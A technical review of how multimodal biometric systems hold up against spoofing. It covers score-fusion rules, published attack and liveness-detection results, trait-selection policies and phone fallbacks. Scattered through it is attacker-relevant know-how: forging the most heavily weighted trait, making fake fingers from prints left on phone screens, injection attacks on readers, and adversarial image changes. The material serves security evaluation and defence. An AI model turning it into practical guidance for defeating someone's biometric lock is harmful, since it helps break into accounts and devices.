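An attacker may present a fake face that the face matcher accepts with probability a, along with their own finger, which the fingerprint matcher accepts with probability p₂. If both traits must pass, the attacker gets in with probability a·p₂. If either is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − p₂), which is at least a, so the second trait gives no protection. Some systems let users choose which traits to present, which raises the same problem.

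The sum rule has no such formula, because the result depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, their averages add, and so do their variances (the squares of the standard deviations).

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. For both traits, impostors' scores average 0 and genuine users' scores average 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The operator sets every rule to a false match rate of 0.1%. The attacker has a perfect fake face, which scores exactly as the victim's real face would, but uses their own finger.

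Under the sum rule, an ordinary impostor's total averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.424. The threshold must be 1.311, which is 3.09 standard deviations above that average, for only 0.1% of these totals to reach it. Genuine users' totals average 2, and 5.2% of them fall below the threshold. The attacker's total averages 1 and reaches the threshold in 23% of attempts.

When a user must pass both matchers, each can be much more lenient. A false match rate of 3.16% for each gives 0.1% for the two together, since 0.0316 × 0.0316 = 0.001. This rate puts each matcher's threshold at 0.557. A genuine user passes one matcher 93% of the time and both 86.5% of the time, so the system rejects 13.5% of genuine attempts. An attacker who passes one matcher as often as a genuine user, and the other at its false match rate, succeeds in 0.93 × 0.0316, or 2.9%, of attempts.

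| Rule, at a false match rate of 0.1% | Genuine users rejected | Perfect fake face with attacker's own finger accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Either may pass | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| Sum | 5.2% | 23.2% |
| Both must pass | 13.5% | 2.9% |

Switching from the sum rule to the both-must-pass rule cuts the attacker's success rate by a factor of eight, but it also rejects 83 more genuine users in every thousand. The operator could loosen the two thresholds until the both-must-pass rule rejected only 5.2% of genuine users, like the sum rule. The attacker would then succeed 7.9% of the time, still far below the sum rule's 23%, but the false match rate for ordinary impostors would rise to 0.66%. If the attacker also has a perfect fake finger, neither rule gives much protection. The sum rule accepts 94.8% of attempts and the both-must-pass rule accepts 86.5%.

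In this example, no other rule can reject fewer genuine users than the sum rule at the same false match rate. The likelihood ratio of a score s is how probable the score is for a genuine user divided by how probable it is for an impostor, which here is e^((2s − 1)/0.18). Multiplying the ratios for the two traits gives e^((2(s₁ + s₂) − 2)/0.18), which depends only on the sum of the scores, so the sum rule is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This holds only for impostors who fake neither trait, as the calculation assumes.

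### One forged trait can be enough

For years, many researchers assumed that an attacker would have to forge every trait to fool a combined system. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, found that forging one trait could be enough to get past a system that combined face and fingerprint. They simulated the forged trait with scores taken from genuine users rather than making fakes, so their result assumes a perfect fake, as in the example above.

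According to *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju, 2010), extra traits may not make a system safer, because each sensor and matcher is another point to attack, and an attacker may get in by beating only some of them.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) tested a system that combined face and fingerprint matchers by likelihood ratio, using scores from 517 real people. At the chosen setting, the system accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors and 90% of genuine users. A simulated perfect copy of the victim's face raised an attacker's chance of being accepted from 0.1% to about 10%, and a simulated perfect copy of the fingerprint raised it to about 70%.

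Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju also proposed two rules to resist such attacks, one based on fuzzy logic and the other extending the likelihood ratio. Akhtar's 2012 doctoral thesis at the University of Cagliari, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, describes the extended likelihood ratio in detail. This rule expands the definition of an impostor to include people who present fake traits. In the published settings, 1% of impostors attempt a forgery, split equally among a fake face, a fake finger and both. A fake face fails 30% of the time and a fake finger 70%. Successful fakes score like genuine traits.

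The share of impostors who succeed with a fake face alone is then 0.40%. This is the sum of 0.333% × 0.7, for those who tried only a fake face, and 0.333% × 0.7 × 0.7, for those who tried both fakes and failed with the finger. Similarly, 0.13% succeed with a fake finger alone and 0.07% with both. The other 99.4% score like ordinary impostors.

These small shares make a big difference to the result. Suppose that, in the invented example, one person scores 0.7 on both traits and another scores 1.4 on the face and 0 on the finger. Both have a total of 1.4 and an ordinary likelihood ratio of 85. The extended rule lowers the first person's ratio only to 77, but it lowers the second person's to below 1 because a forged face with the wrong finger is now a likely explanation. A genuine user with a cut or dirty finger may produce the same uneven scores and be turned away.

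The rule also needs numbers that nobody knows in advance, such as how many impostors will try a fake and how often each kind of fake will work. Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledged in their slides *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks* that people had so far rated the security of each trait subjectively, for example as low, medium or high.

### Tests with real fakes

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues at Cagliari then tested whether actual fakes score as well as genuine traits. Their paper, *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (2012), confirmed that forging one trait can be enough to fool a system that checks several, but found that assuming a perfect fake can be too pessimistic. Akhtar, a member of the group, reports the numbers in the thesis.

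The fake fingers were made in four materials, with 142 fingers copied in one and 80 in each of the others. The owners cooperated in making all of them, which gives better copies than an attacker could usually get. The fake faces were photos on a laptop screen or on paper. One set resembled the enrolled pictures, and another consisted of personal photos like those an attacker might find online. No collection had fake faces and fake fingers of the same people, so Akhtar paired faces with fingers at random to create "virtual" users and averaged the results over 25 runs.

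The table shows results for the most convincing fake fingers and for photos that resembled the enrolled ones. The product rule multiplies the two scores. All thresholds are set to give a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Rule | Genuine users rejected | Fake face accepted | Fake finger accepted | Simulated perfect finger accepted | Both faked, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 22.8% | 8.84% | 21.7% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
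| Product | 8.6% | 0.30% | 53.4% | 90.6% | 56.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8.9% | 0.14% | 56.2% | 92.4% | 57.5% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 9.5% | 0.16% | 56.1% | 91.0% | 57.3% |

Although the fake fingers were far from perfect, three of the four rules accepted more than half of them when they were presented with the attacker's own face. In a second test with less convincing fake fingers, the likelihood ratio rule accepted 10%, compared with the 94% expected if the fakes were perfect. For faces, the assumption of a perfect fake was close to the truth when the photo resembled the enrolled picture, because a screen or print leaves few marks that disturb a face matcher.

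A fake face alone achieved almost nothing under three of the rules because the fingerprint matcher was much more accurate and so got most of the weight. An attacker therefore gains most by forging the trait with the most weight, which in 2012 was the fingerprint. Face matchers have improved greatly since then, so a similar rule trained today would probably give the face more weight, and victims' faces are much easier to find online than their fingerprints.

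The extended likelihood ratio hardly helped. Akhtar describes it as significantly worse than the standard rules and blames its assumption of perfect fakes, but the tables mostly show it performing about the same as the plain likelihood ratio. The weak face matcher may be another reason. The extended rule relies on disagreement between the traits' scores, but this matcher often gave strangers scores similar to those of genuine users, so a stranger's face score did not disagree strongly enough with the fake finger's score.

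Akhtar also found that combined systems were harder to fool with fakes of both traits than a single matcher was with a fake of its own trait. A simulation study, *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), found that this is generally but not always true.

### A model of imperfect fakes

Making fakes of many kinds for every new system is slow work. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, therefore looked for a formula that could simulate them. They noticed that the scores of real fakes always lay between those of impostors and those of genuine users, and modelled a fake's score as

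S_F = α·S_G + (1 − α)·S_I

where S_G is a randomly chosen genuine score, S_I a randomly chosen impostor score and α a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the fake is perfect, and if α is 0, it is no better than the attacker's own trait. The value of α varies from one attempt to the next, since even a good method produces some bad copies. Its average comes directly from measured scores:

average α = (average fake − average impostor) / (average genuine − average impostor)

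If impostors average 0.1, genuine users 0.9 and fakes 0.42, for instance, the average α is 0.32/0.8, or 0.4.

Biggio and colleagues fitted the model to nine collections of fakes, which fell into six groups.

| Fakes | Average α | Share of attempts with α above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers, weakest group | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Fingers, middle group | 0.23 | 12.33% |
| Fingers, strongest group | 0.40 | 35.67% |
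| Faces: personal photos and masks | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Faces: printed photos | 0.78 | 89.83% |
| Faces: photos on a screen, similar to the enrolled picture | 0.91 | 98.75% |

The value of α depended mainly on how a fake was made and very little on the sensor or matcher. A designer can therefore simulate a known kind of fake on a new system using only the α values for that fake and the system's genuine and impostor scores.

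In the worked example, a fake face with α fixed at 0.91 passes the sum rule 16% of the time and the both-must-pass rule 2.8% of the time. With α fixed at 0.4, it passes each rule about 0.7% of the time. The both-must-pass rule is therefore most useful against excellent fakes. If α varies, as it does for actual fakes, the best copies get through more often than one would expect from the average.

A fusion rule uses only scores, so the same formula could in principle describe a live attacker whose patterned glasses raise the face score. However, Biggio and colleagues fitted the formula only to presentation attacks, and scores from adversarial patterns may be distributed differently.

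### Comparing the rules

The 2016 paper also tested ten fusion rules on newer fakes that were not used to build the model. The faces came from 50 people and the fingerprints from 500 fingers, again paired at random. Each rule's threshold was set to reject 2% of genuine users. Two of the rules were new. One includes simulated fakes from the strongest groups in the likelihood ratio, and the other trains a support vector machine classifier to separate genuine users from a mixture of ordinary impostors and simulated fakes.

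| Rule | Ordinary impostors accepted | Fake finger accepted | Fake face accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio with simulated fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

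The minimum rule accepts a person only if both scores reach the same threshold. It accepted more than twice as many fake fingers as the sum rule, the opposite of what the worked example suggests. The example compares the rules at the same false match rate, while this test held genuine rejections at 2%. To reject so few genuine users, the minimum rule needed a low threshold, which many attackers could reach with their own faces. The example also assumes two equally good matchers, but the face matcher in this test was clearly weaker. Separate thresholds for the two traits might have done better, but none of the ten rules used them.

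The product rule did surprisingly well. It penalises uneven scores without any training on fakes. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.6 have the same sum as 1.0 and 0.2, but their product is 0.36, against 0.2 for the uneven pair. Biggio and colleagues tested the rules on a mixture of impostors in which half faked nothing, a quarter had a fake finger and a quarter had a fake face. The product rule accepted 7.1% of these impostors, compared with 8.8% and 9.3% for the two new rules and 13.7% for the extended likelihood ratio. On simulated fakes of the strongest kinds, the trained classifier did best, accepting 14.0%, while the product rule accepted 17.1%.

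The results varied so much from run to run that the small differences between the best rules don't show which is safest. For example, the classifier accepted 19.1% of fake faces on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5 percentage points. Even the lowest acceptance rate for fake fingers, 17.9%, is too high for a bank. A good rule reduces the damage from a forged trait, but a system that turns away only 2% of its users still needs some way to detect fakes.

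### Adding liveness scores

A liveness check usually runs before the matcher and can reject a user on its own. If every trait has its own check, wrongful rejections add up, as they do when each of several sensors can block entry.

An alternative is to feed the liveness scores into the fusion. Early work by Marasco and colleagues ignored the match score of any trait that looked fake, so a user wrongly flagged on one trait could still get in with the others. Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, combined match and liveness scores for one face and four fingers. They discarded any of the five samples that lay too far from the median and averaged the rest.

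For example, suppose an attacker has one fake finger that scores 0.9, while the attacker's face and other fingers score 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.15. The average is 0.26, but the median is 0.1, and the method discards the 0.9. The method also helps a genuine user whose face and fingers score 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.95, but who has one injured finger that scores 0.2. The average is 0.76, but the method discards the 0.2 and gets 0.9. The method needs at least three samples, because the median of two scores is their average. If three of the five samples are fakes, the median moves towards their scores, and the system then depends on the liveness scores.

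Wild and colleagues measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the system rejects genuine users at the same rate as it accepts impostors. They tested 85 virtual people with zero to five fakes per attempt. The sum rule made no errors without fakes, but its error rose to 2.32% with one fake and 12.24% with five. The new method's error was 0.47% without fakes and between 0.81% and 1.81% with them. Rejecting everyone with a suspicious liveness score gave an error of about 22%. All these figures assume a separate threshold for each number of fakes, which makes every method look better than it would in practice. A real system has to choose one threshold without knowing how many fakes an attacker will bring.

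The match score can also help the liveness check. In practice, fakes tend to score lower than the genuine trait, and Wild and colleagues used this to reduce the error of their fingerprint liveness check from 18.36% to 13.86%. The improvement depends on the fakes being imperfect.

Adding a liveness score to the other scores doesn't help much against a live attacker in patterned glasses, because the attacker's real face gets a high liveness score and so makes the attacker look more genuine. The system then has to rely on the low match score from the attacker's own finger, so the choice between the sum rule and a stricter one matters more for this attack than for a photo.

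### Are the traits independent?

All the formulas above assume that the matchers' errors are independent. Most of the experiments could not test this assumption because they paired one person's face with another's fingerprints, which makes the two independent by construction. Wild and colleagues defend the practice because, they argue, faces and fingerprints can be assumed to be independent. The 517 people in the 2017 paper supplied both their own face and fingerprint, but the likelihood ratio rule still treated the scores as independent.

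If the mistakes of two matchers have a correlation ρ, the probability that both make a mistake is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

In the worked example, both matchers must pass, and each accepts 3.16% of ordinary impostors. If their errors are independent, the system accepts 0.1% of these impostors, but a correlation of 0.1 would raise that to 0.41%. Correlation helps genuine users, because more of the failures fall on the same people. If each matcher rejects 7% of genuine users and the correlation is 0.3, the system rejects 11.6% of them instead of 13.5%.

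If one camera captures both the face and the iris, errors in the two checks are likely to be related. Motion blur or poor light spoils both images, so genuine users would tend to fail both checks together. There is less reason to expect a stranger who looks like the user to also have a similar iris.

If the face and iris checks share a camera, a sufficiently sharp picture of the victim on a single display might supply both traits, so the two fakes would tend to succeed or fail together. A video of the victim speaking could likewise supply both the face and the voice. Adversarial glasses with patterned frames leave the attacker's own irises visible, so an iris check should reject the attacker even on the same camera. A fingerprint reader would force the attacker to copy a trait that a picture of the face does not contain.

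## Letting users choose which traits to present

A fingerprint reader stops an attacker in adversarial glasses only if the system requires a fingerprint, and many don't. A user may have a bandaged finger, a face mask or a phone with a broken sensor, and requiring every trait would lock that person out. These systems therefore accept some of the traits, or a fallback such as a PIN. This is normal on phones. Android's rules for phone makers strongly recommend asking for only one biometric at a time, so on a phone with face and fingerprint sensors, either one is enough.

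An attacker can try any combination of traits the system accepts, so a strict combination protects the account only if the system accepts no easier one.

### Weakest entry, union and budget

*Flexibility Has a Price* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure the security lost by letting users choose which traits to present. A system that recognises faces, irises and hands can accept seven combinations: any single trait, any pair, or all three. Each accepted combination is an entry point. A policy lists the accepted combinations, sets a threshold score for each, and fixes an attempt budget, the number of tries an account allows in a given period.

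If p_S is the probability that entry S accepts an impostor, the weakest-entry risk is the largest of these probabilities. The union risk U is the probability that at least one entry accepts the impostor. It always lies between two limits:

max p_S ≤ U ≤ sum of all p_S

Suppose 1,000 strangers each try two entries, meaning two permitted combinations of traits, and each entry accepts ten of them. The weakest-entry risk, which is the highest false-accept rate of any single entry, is 1%. The union risk, which is the share of strangers accepted by at least one entry, is also 1% if the same ten strangers fool both entries, but 2% if no stranger fools both. Separate error rates for each entry can't distinguish these cases, so a tester has to score every entry on samples from the same people.

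The number of attempts allowed determines how much of the union risk an impostor can use. An impostor who keeps the same samples and switches to another combination after each rejection reaches the full union risk after trying every allowed combination, and further tries with those samples add nothing. An impostor who captures fresh samples between tries can exceed the union risk, but fresh samples also help against a system that allows only one combination.

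### From 507 acceptances to 301 impostor trials

Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured these risks on a collection they call MULB+. They used 27 of its 136 identities to choose the recognition software and the other 109 for the evaluation. The software consisted of publicly available networks, which they did not train further. They set each combination's threshold to accept 1% of impostors in a separate group of people, then ran 6,804 impostor trials, each comparing one identity's pictures with another's account. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

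| Traits presented | Impostor trials accepted | Share of 6,804 | Genuine attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 70 | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Iris | 74 | 1.09% | 21.10% |
| Hand | 82 | 1.21% | 1.53% |
| Face and iris | 68 | 1.00% | 0.92% |
| Face and hand | 67 | 0.98% | 0.31% |
| Iris and hand | 77 | 1.13% | 0.00% |
| All three | 69 | 1.01% | 0.31% |

The hand alone is the weakest entry, with a risk of 1.21%. The seven entries together accepted impostors 507 times, but this total counts a trial once for every entry that accepted it. Impostors got past exactly one entry in 171 trials and two or more in 130. That is 301 of the 6,804 trials, a union risk of 4.42%, or 3.7 times the risk of the hand alone.

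Most of the increase comes from the single traits. Together they accepted 225 distinct trials, a union risk of 3.31%, with almost no overlap. The four combinations of traits produced another 281 acceptances but added only 76 new trials. A stranger whose hand resembles the victim's seldom has a similar face too, which is the reason for requiring a second trait. But when one trait is enough, it also means that each trait accepts different strangers.

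An impostor who could use only the face entry would succeed in 1.03% of trials. Switching entries raised this to 2.12% with two attempts, 3.31% with three and 4.42% with seven. A limit of five attempts, like Face ID's, would leave at least three quarters of the seven-attempt risk.

The effect was weaker on VidTIMIT, a collection of videos of 43 people speaking. Face recognition alone, the weakest option, accepted 1.68% of 1,312 impostor trials, while 2.52% were accepted by at least one of face, voice or the two combined. The difference is only eleven trials, and its 95% confidence interval reaches zero, so the VidTIMIT results don't establish that letting users choose added any risk.

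### How far the figures carry

Each identity in MULB+ combines one person's irises and hands with a stranger's face, like the "virtual" users in the fusion tests. If real impostors who resemble the victim in one trait also tend to resemble them in another, the entries overlap more and the union risk is lower.

The thresholds are also much looser than a phone's. When a system accepts any of several entries of roughly equal strength, the combined risk can be several times that of the weakest entry alone, at any threshold. When one entry is much weaker than the others, the combined risk is close to that entry's own. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts a random stranger's chance of unlocking a device with a fingerprint at less than one in 50,000, against one in a million for Face ID. A phone that accepted either would let in about one stranger in 48,000, hardly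 worse than the fingerprint alone. Extra entries of the same kind increase the risk more. Apple's fingerprint figure rises to one in 10,000 when the owner enrols five fingers, five times the risk of one finger.

The largest gap is that Wang, Zhang and colleagues excluded presentation attacks, so all these percentages are for impostors who fake nothing. An attacker with a good fake of one trait would choose the entry that asks for that trait alone, so the union risk is at least that entry's spoof acceptance rate, which may be tens of percent.

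### Choosing which combinations to accept

The paper proposes a procedure for choosing a policy. The operator specifies the highest acceptable risk from impostors and how often the system must accept each group of users with limited options, such as people with an injured hand or a covered face. The acceptance requirement applies to a single attempt, because allowing retries would also give impostors more chances.

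The software then checks every set of accepted combinations that serves all the required groups, which is at most 127 sets for three traits. For each set, it tries several attempt budgets and several ways of dividing the permitted risk among the entries, and loosens the thresholds as far as the risk limit allows. It discards any policy that rejects one of the groups too often and keeps the one with the best overall acceptance rate. Because the best of many candidates may have scored highest by chance, the software tests it again on people it has not seen. If it finds no suitable policy, it can report this and name the requirements that failed.

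The paper's experiments don't test this procedure, but the MULB+ results suggest the kind of choice an operator would face. Iris recognition alone rejected a fifth of genuine attempts and accepted its own set of impostors. An operator could stop accepting the iris alone and still serve someone with a covered face, who could present iris and hand, and someone with an injured hand, who could present face and iris. Only people who can present only an iris would lose access.

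### Leaving out the trait that gives the impostor away

Letting users choose also causes trouble in systems that add up evidence from several traits. The likelihood ratio rule can do this with logarithms. A score more typical of the genuine user adds a positive number, a score more typical of an impostor adds a negative one, and a trait that the user doesn't present adds zero. The system then compares the total with a threshold.

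*Information-Theoretic Performance Evaluation of Multibiometric Fusion under Modality Selection Attacks* (Murakami, Kaga and Takahashi, 2016) describes the modality selection attack, in which an impostor presents only the traits that contribute positive numbers to the total. In the invented example with two equally good matchers, a face score of 0.9 contributes 4.4 and the impostor's own finger, scoring 0, contributes −5.6. The total is −1.1, far below the threshold of about 3.5. Without the finger, the total is 4.4 and the system accepts the impostor.

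At that threshold, ordinary impostors who always chose their best traits would get in about 0.7% of the time instead of 0.1%. The operator could raise the threshold to bring this back to 0.1%, but the system would then reject about 10% of genuine users, even if they also presented only their best traits. When both traits were compulsory, it rejected 5.2%. A perfect fake face would succeed about half the time, up from 23%.

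Murakami and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the score distributions of genuine users and impostors are. The divergence is smaller when both groups choose their best traits than when everyone presents every trait, so letting people choose reduces accuracy overall. The proof assumes that impostors know which of their traits will score best, which is true of someone holding a fake face but not of an ordinary stranger, who would have to guess.

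Deleting the templates of traits on which a particular user usually scores badly hardly helps if users may still choose which traits to present, but does help if they must present all the remaining ones. Murakami, Kaga and Takahashi (2017) proved this in *Modality Selection Attacks and Modality Restriction in Likelihood-Ratio Based Biometric Score Fusion*.

### Hiding which traits a user presented

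A record of which traits someone presents can reveal an injury or a disability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore designed SuperMBA, a login system that checks that a user has presented a permitted combination of traits without showing its servers which combination the user chose. Their example is logging in to government services through Singpass, Singapore's digital identity system.

Two servers, run by different organisations, hold the user's templates in masked form. The phone turns the captured traits into a vector and adds a random number to each entry. To hide a 5, for example, it might add 20 and send 25 to both servers. One server holds 13 of the 20 and the other holds 7, so neither can recover the 5 alone. The service provider supplies these random numbers in advance, along with others that let the servers multiply masked values.

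Every account has seven template slots, and random dummy vectors fill the ones the user hasn't enrolled. The servers score the new vector against all seven slots and subtract each slot's threshold from its score. The phone sends a masked list with a 1 in the position of the chosen combination and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the results by this list leaves only the result for that combination. If the policy forbids the combination, the calculation subtracts a number large enough to force a rejection. The provider receives only a yes or no, and each attempt uses up part of the budget whether it succeeds, fails or is interrupted.

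Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved that one dishonest server can make an attempt fail but has only a negligible chance of getting a false decision accepted. The proof assumes that the two servers don't collude, that the provider prepares the random numbers honestly and that the phone's software is genuine. SuperMBA can't hide everything from the provider, because the decision gives some information about which traits the user presented. If the iris alone fails 20% of the time and the face alone fails 1% of the time, a rejection makes it more likely that the user presented only an iris.

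The servers' part of an attempt takes 6.42 milliseconds on MULB+ and 6.03 on VidTIMIT. The whole online exchange takes about 16 milliseconds on a fast local network and about 0.8 seconds on a simulated long-distance connection. The provider needs roughly two seconds to prepare the random numbers for each MULB+ attempt, but can do that beforehand. The protocol made the same decisions as an unprotected calculation with the same rounding in all 99,834 comparisons on MULB+.

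### When the phone asks for a PIN

Most phone users already have a flexible policy that includes a PIN as an option. Apple lets users enter the passcode at any time instead of using Face ID. Face ID can also work with a face mask, but only for 6.5 hours after an event such as a successful match or a passcode entry.

Android lets even the weakest class of biometric open the lock screen. Sensors in that class may accept up to 30% of fakes in Android's tests, compared with 7% of basic fakes for the strongest class. If one sensor locks after too many failures, the phone must also lock any sensor of a lower class. Android only recommends locking other sensors of the same class, so on some phones an attacker who runs out of face attempts could then try the fingerprint reader.

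The PIN adds more to the union risk when the system allows more guesses. Android cites a study in which 100 guesses found 16.2% of real PINs. The minimum rules for Android 16 allowed 110 guesses in 24 hours. A later update to that version introduced a default limit of 12 guesses in 24 hours and 20 in total.

A thief who has watched the owner type the PIN can enter it instead of passing the Face ID check. AppleInsider's *If both your iPhone and passcode get stolen, you're in deep trouble*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a victim who lost about $10,000 from her bank account this way.

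Apple responded by removing the passcode fallback in some situations. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that, away from familiar places such as home and work, actions like using saved passwords require Face ID or Touch ID, with no passcode alternative. Changing the Apple Account password also requires an hour's wait and a second biometric check. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026), the protection is now on by default. The passcode still works for Apple Pay purchases.

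Developers of Android banking apps can choose whether to accept a strong biometric, a weaker one or the screen-lock PIN, as Android's *Biometrics* describes. Google's optional Identity Check overrides part of that choice. Android Authority's *Google is expanding a key anti-theft feature* (2025) reports that, outside trusted places, it removes the PIN as a fallback in every app that uses the system's biometric prompt. This removes the easiest way in for a thief who knows the PIN, but it adds no check against someone who can fool the face or fingerprint sensor, and an owner whose sensor fails may have to go home to use the app.

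NIST's guidelines for online services require a non-biometric alternative for every user, and allow biometrics only together with a physical device the user has. After five failed matches in a row, or ten if the system has an adequate liveness check, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with the liveness check, the system must switch off the biometric and offer another factor the user has already set up, which may be a PIN or a different trait. The fallback replaces only the biometric, so an attacker who knows the PIN still needs the device.

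## How hard it is to fake a fingerprint, an iris or a voice

Requiring a second trait adds roughly the difficulty of faking that trait to an attack. The three usual choices, fingerprint, iris and voice, differ greatly in how hard they are to fake. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for signing in without passwords, provides a common scale in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). It sorts fakes into three levels by the time, skill, equipment and access to the victim's trait they require. A layperson can make a Level A fake within a day, using ordinary equipment. Level B takes up to a week and some skill, and Level C takes longer and needs experts or special equipment.

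### Fingerprints

A fingerprint reader records the pattern of ridges on the skin. Optical readers photograph a finger pressed against glass, while many phone sensors measure small electrical differences between ridges and valleys. Matching software typically compares the points where ridges end or split. A moulded copy of the ridges reproduces these points, so the software accepts it unless a liveness check detects that it isn't skin.

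People leave fingerprints on whatever they touch, including the phone that the fingerprint protects. FIDO puts a paper printout of such a print at Level A, a moulded finger at Level B, and fakes that also reproduce sweat or veins at Level C.

LivDet is a competition, held since 2009, for software that detects fake fingerprints from the image alone. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, for which the team made two groups of fakes. They copied one group from the fingers of people who cooperated. For the other, they photographed the traces that fingers had left on phone screens and reconstructed the ridges from the photos. The organisers supplied no training data, so developers had to choose their own.

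Three entries competed on images from two optical scanners. UNIFESP is a Brazilian university, and Dermalog and JIIOV are companies.

| Entry | Real fingers rejected by liveness check (BPCER) | Fakes passed by liveness check (APCER) | Genuine attempts rejected by whole system | Fakes accepted by whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 7.5% | 16.4% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Dermalog | 1.0% | 96.2% | 18.8% | 50.7% |
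| JIIOV | 1.3% | 27.3% | 19.2% | 16.5% |

UNIFESP's system stopped nearly all the fakes only because it rejected nearly everybody, real users included. Dermalog's liveness check did much better in another part of the same competition, where it accepted between 1% and 58% of fakes, depending on the scanner and the group. Every entry used the same threshold, and the paper warns that calibration alone can make a good detector unusable.

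JIIOV had the most balanced system, but its performance depended heavily on how the fakes were made. On one scanner, the whole system accepted 4.5% of the fakes made with the owner's cooperation and 30.5% of those made from prints on phone screens. On the other, the figures were 5.0% and 25.9%. This is surprising, because a cooperative owner allows a cleaner copy. Orrù and colleagues attribute the difference to the unusual phone-screen technique. The two groups of fakes also used partly different materials, but both included latex, and in a subset of the images JIIOV's check passed 8% of the latex fakes made with cooperation and 58% of those made from phone screens. FIDO's tests exclude moulds taken directly from a cooperating finger, so the phone-screen figures are closer to what FIDO considers a realistic attack.

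Even a fingerprint reader that accepted 30% of fakes would stop about 70% of the attackers who had already fooled a face matcher, if the two results were independent. But these percentages come from optical scanners, and the same fakes might unlock a phone or laptop at a different rate because those devices use their own sensors and software.

A separate part of the competition used ordinary phone cameras to photograph fingers without contact. The only entry, from Dermalog, was at least 95% accurate on two iPhones and a Samsung phone, all of which were in its training data. On a Huawei phone it had not seen, it rejected 93% of real fingers. The echo-based face checks had the same weakness on unfamiliar phones.

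Liveness software for fingerprints improved quickly between 2011 and 2017. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2016) reports accuracy of about 70% in 2011 and 90% in 2015, and *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017* (2018) reports about 95% for the best entry in 2017. The best figure in the main 2025 contest was 89%, but that test had new fakes and no matching training data, so the lower figure does not mean the software got worse.

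An attacker who can tamper with the connection between the reader and the device may not need a fake finger. Some readers send an image of the print to the computer, and an attacker could replace it with a stored one. Others compare the print themselves and send only the result, so the attacker would try to forge a positive result. Both are injection attacks, like the false USB camera that once replayed infrared pictures to Windows Hello. The main defence is for the reader and the device to authenticate each other and protect the messages between them. A liveness check that examines only the finger cannot replace this. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, recommends ordinary information security practices from sensor to decision, and says an international standard for detecting injection attacks is still in development.

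The third LivDet challenge suggests what someone with access to that path could do. The organisers made small computed changes to the stored images of fakes. They assumed no knowledge of the systems under attack, so they used a substitute network to compute the changes. For one material, the share of fakes that passed JIIOV's check rose from 31% to 78%, while the share that passed UNIFESP's fell from 27% to 1%. Dermalog's software often failed to read the altered images, which in practice would mean a rejection. Orrù and colleagues describe their attack as relatively naive, so a more determined attacker could probably do better. However, they changed only image files and did not make altered fake fingers to place on a scanner.

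### Irises

The iris is the coloured ring around the pupil, and its fine texture differs from person to person and even between a person's two eyes. Most iris systems photograph it in near-infrared light because the pigment in dark eyes hides the texture in visible light but not in near-infrared.

Iris cameras use infrared light, which makes the source material for a fake harder to get. FIDO lists a photo from social media as a possible source for the simplest iris fakes, but warns that typical colour photos do not show the texture of dark eyes. The texture of light eyes, such as blue ones, may be visible. For the most elaborate fakes, FIDO assumes a high-quality near-infrared photo, which few people have published. Most phone screens also appear black in an infrared iris camera's image. Hu and colleagues warned that Red Bleed's modified display weakens that protection, but they did not test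 it on an iris reader.

FIDO puts a printed iris at Level A, a print with a contact lens on top at Level B, and a contact lens or artificial eye that carries a specific person's pattern at Level C. Ordinary coloured lenses from a shop cover the wearer's own iris with a decorative texture, so they help someone who wants to avoid recognition, for example when applying for a duplicate identity document. They would not make the wearer match a chosen victim, so a system that asks for an iris as a second check on a claimed identity would normally reject someone wearing them, even without a liveness check.

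Detecting fake irises has proved difficult. In the 2020 edition of LivDet-Iris, a competition for detecting them, the best entry accepted 59.1% of the fakes on average and rejected 0.46% of real eyes, according to *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020). That edition was the first to include irises shown on screens, artificial eyes and the eyes of dead people.

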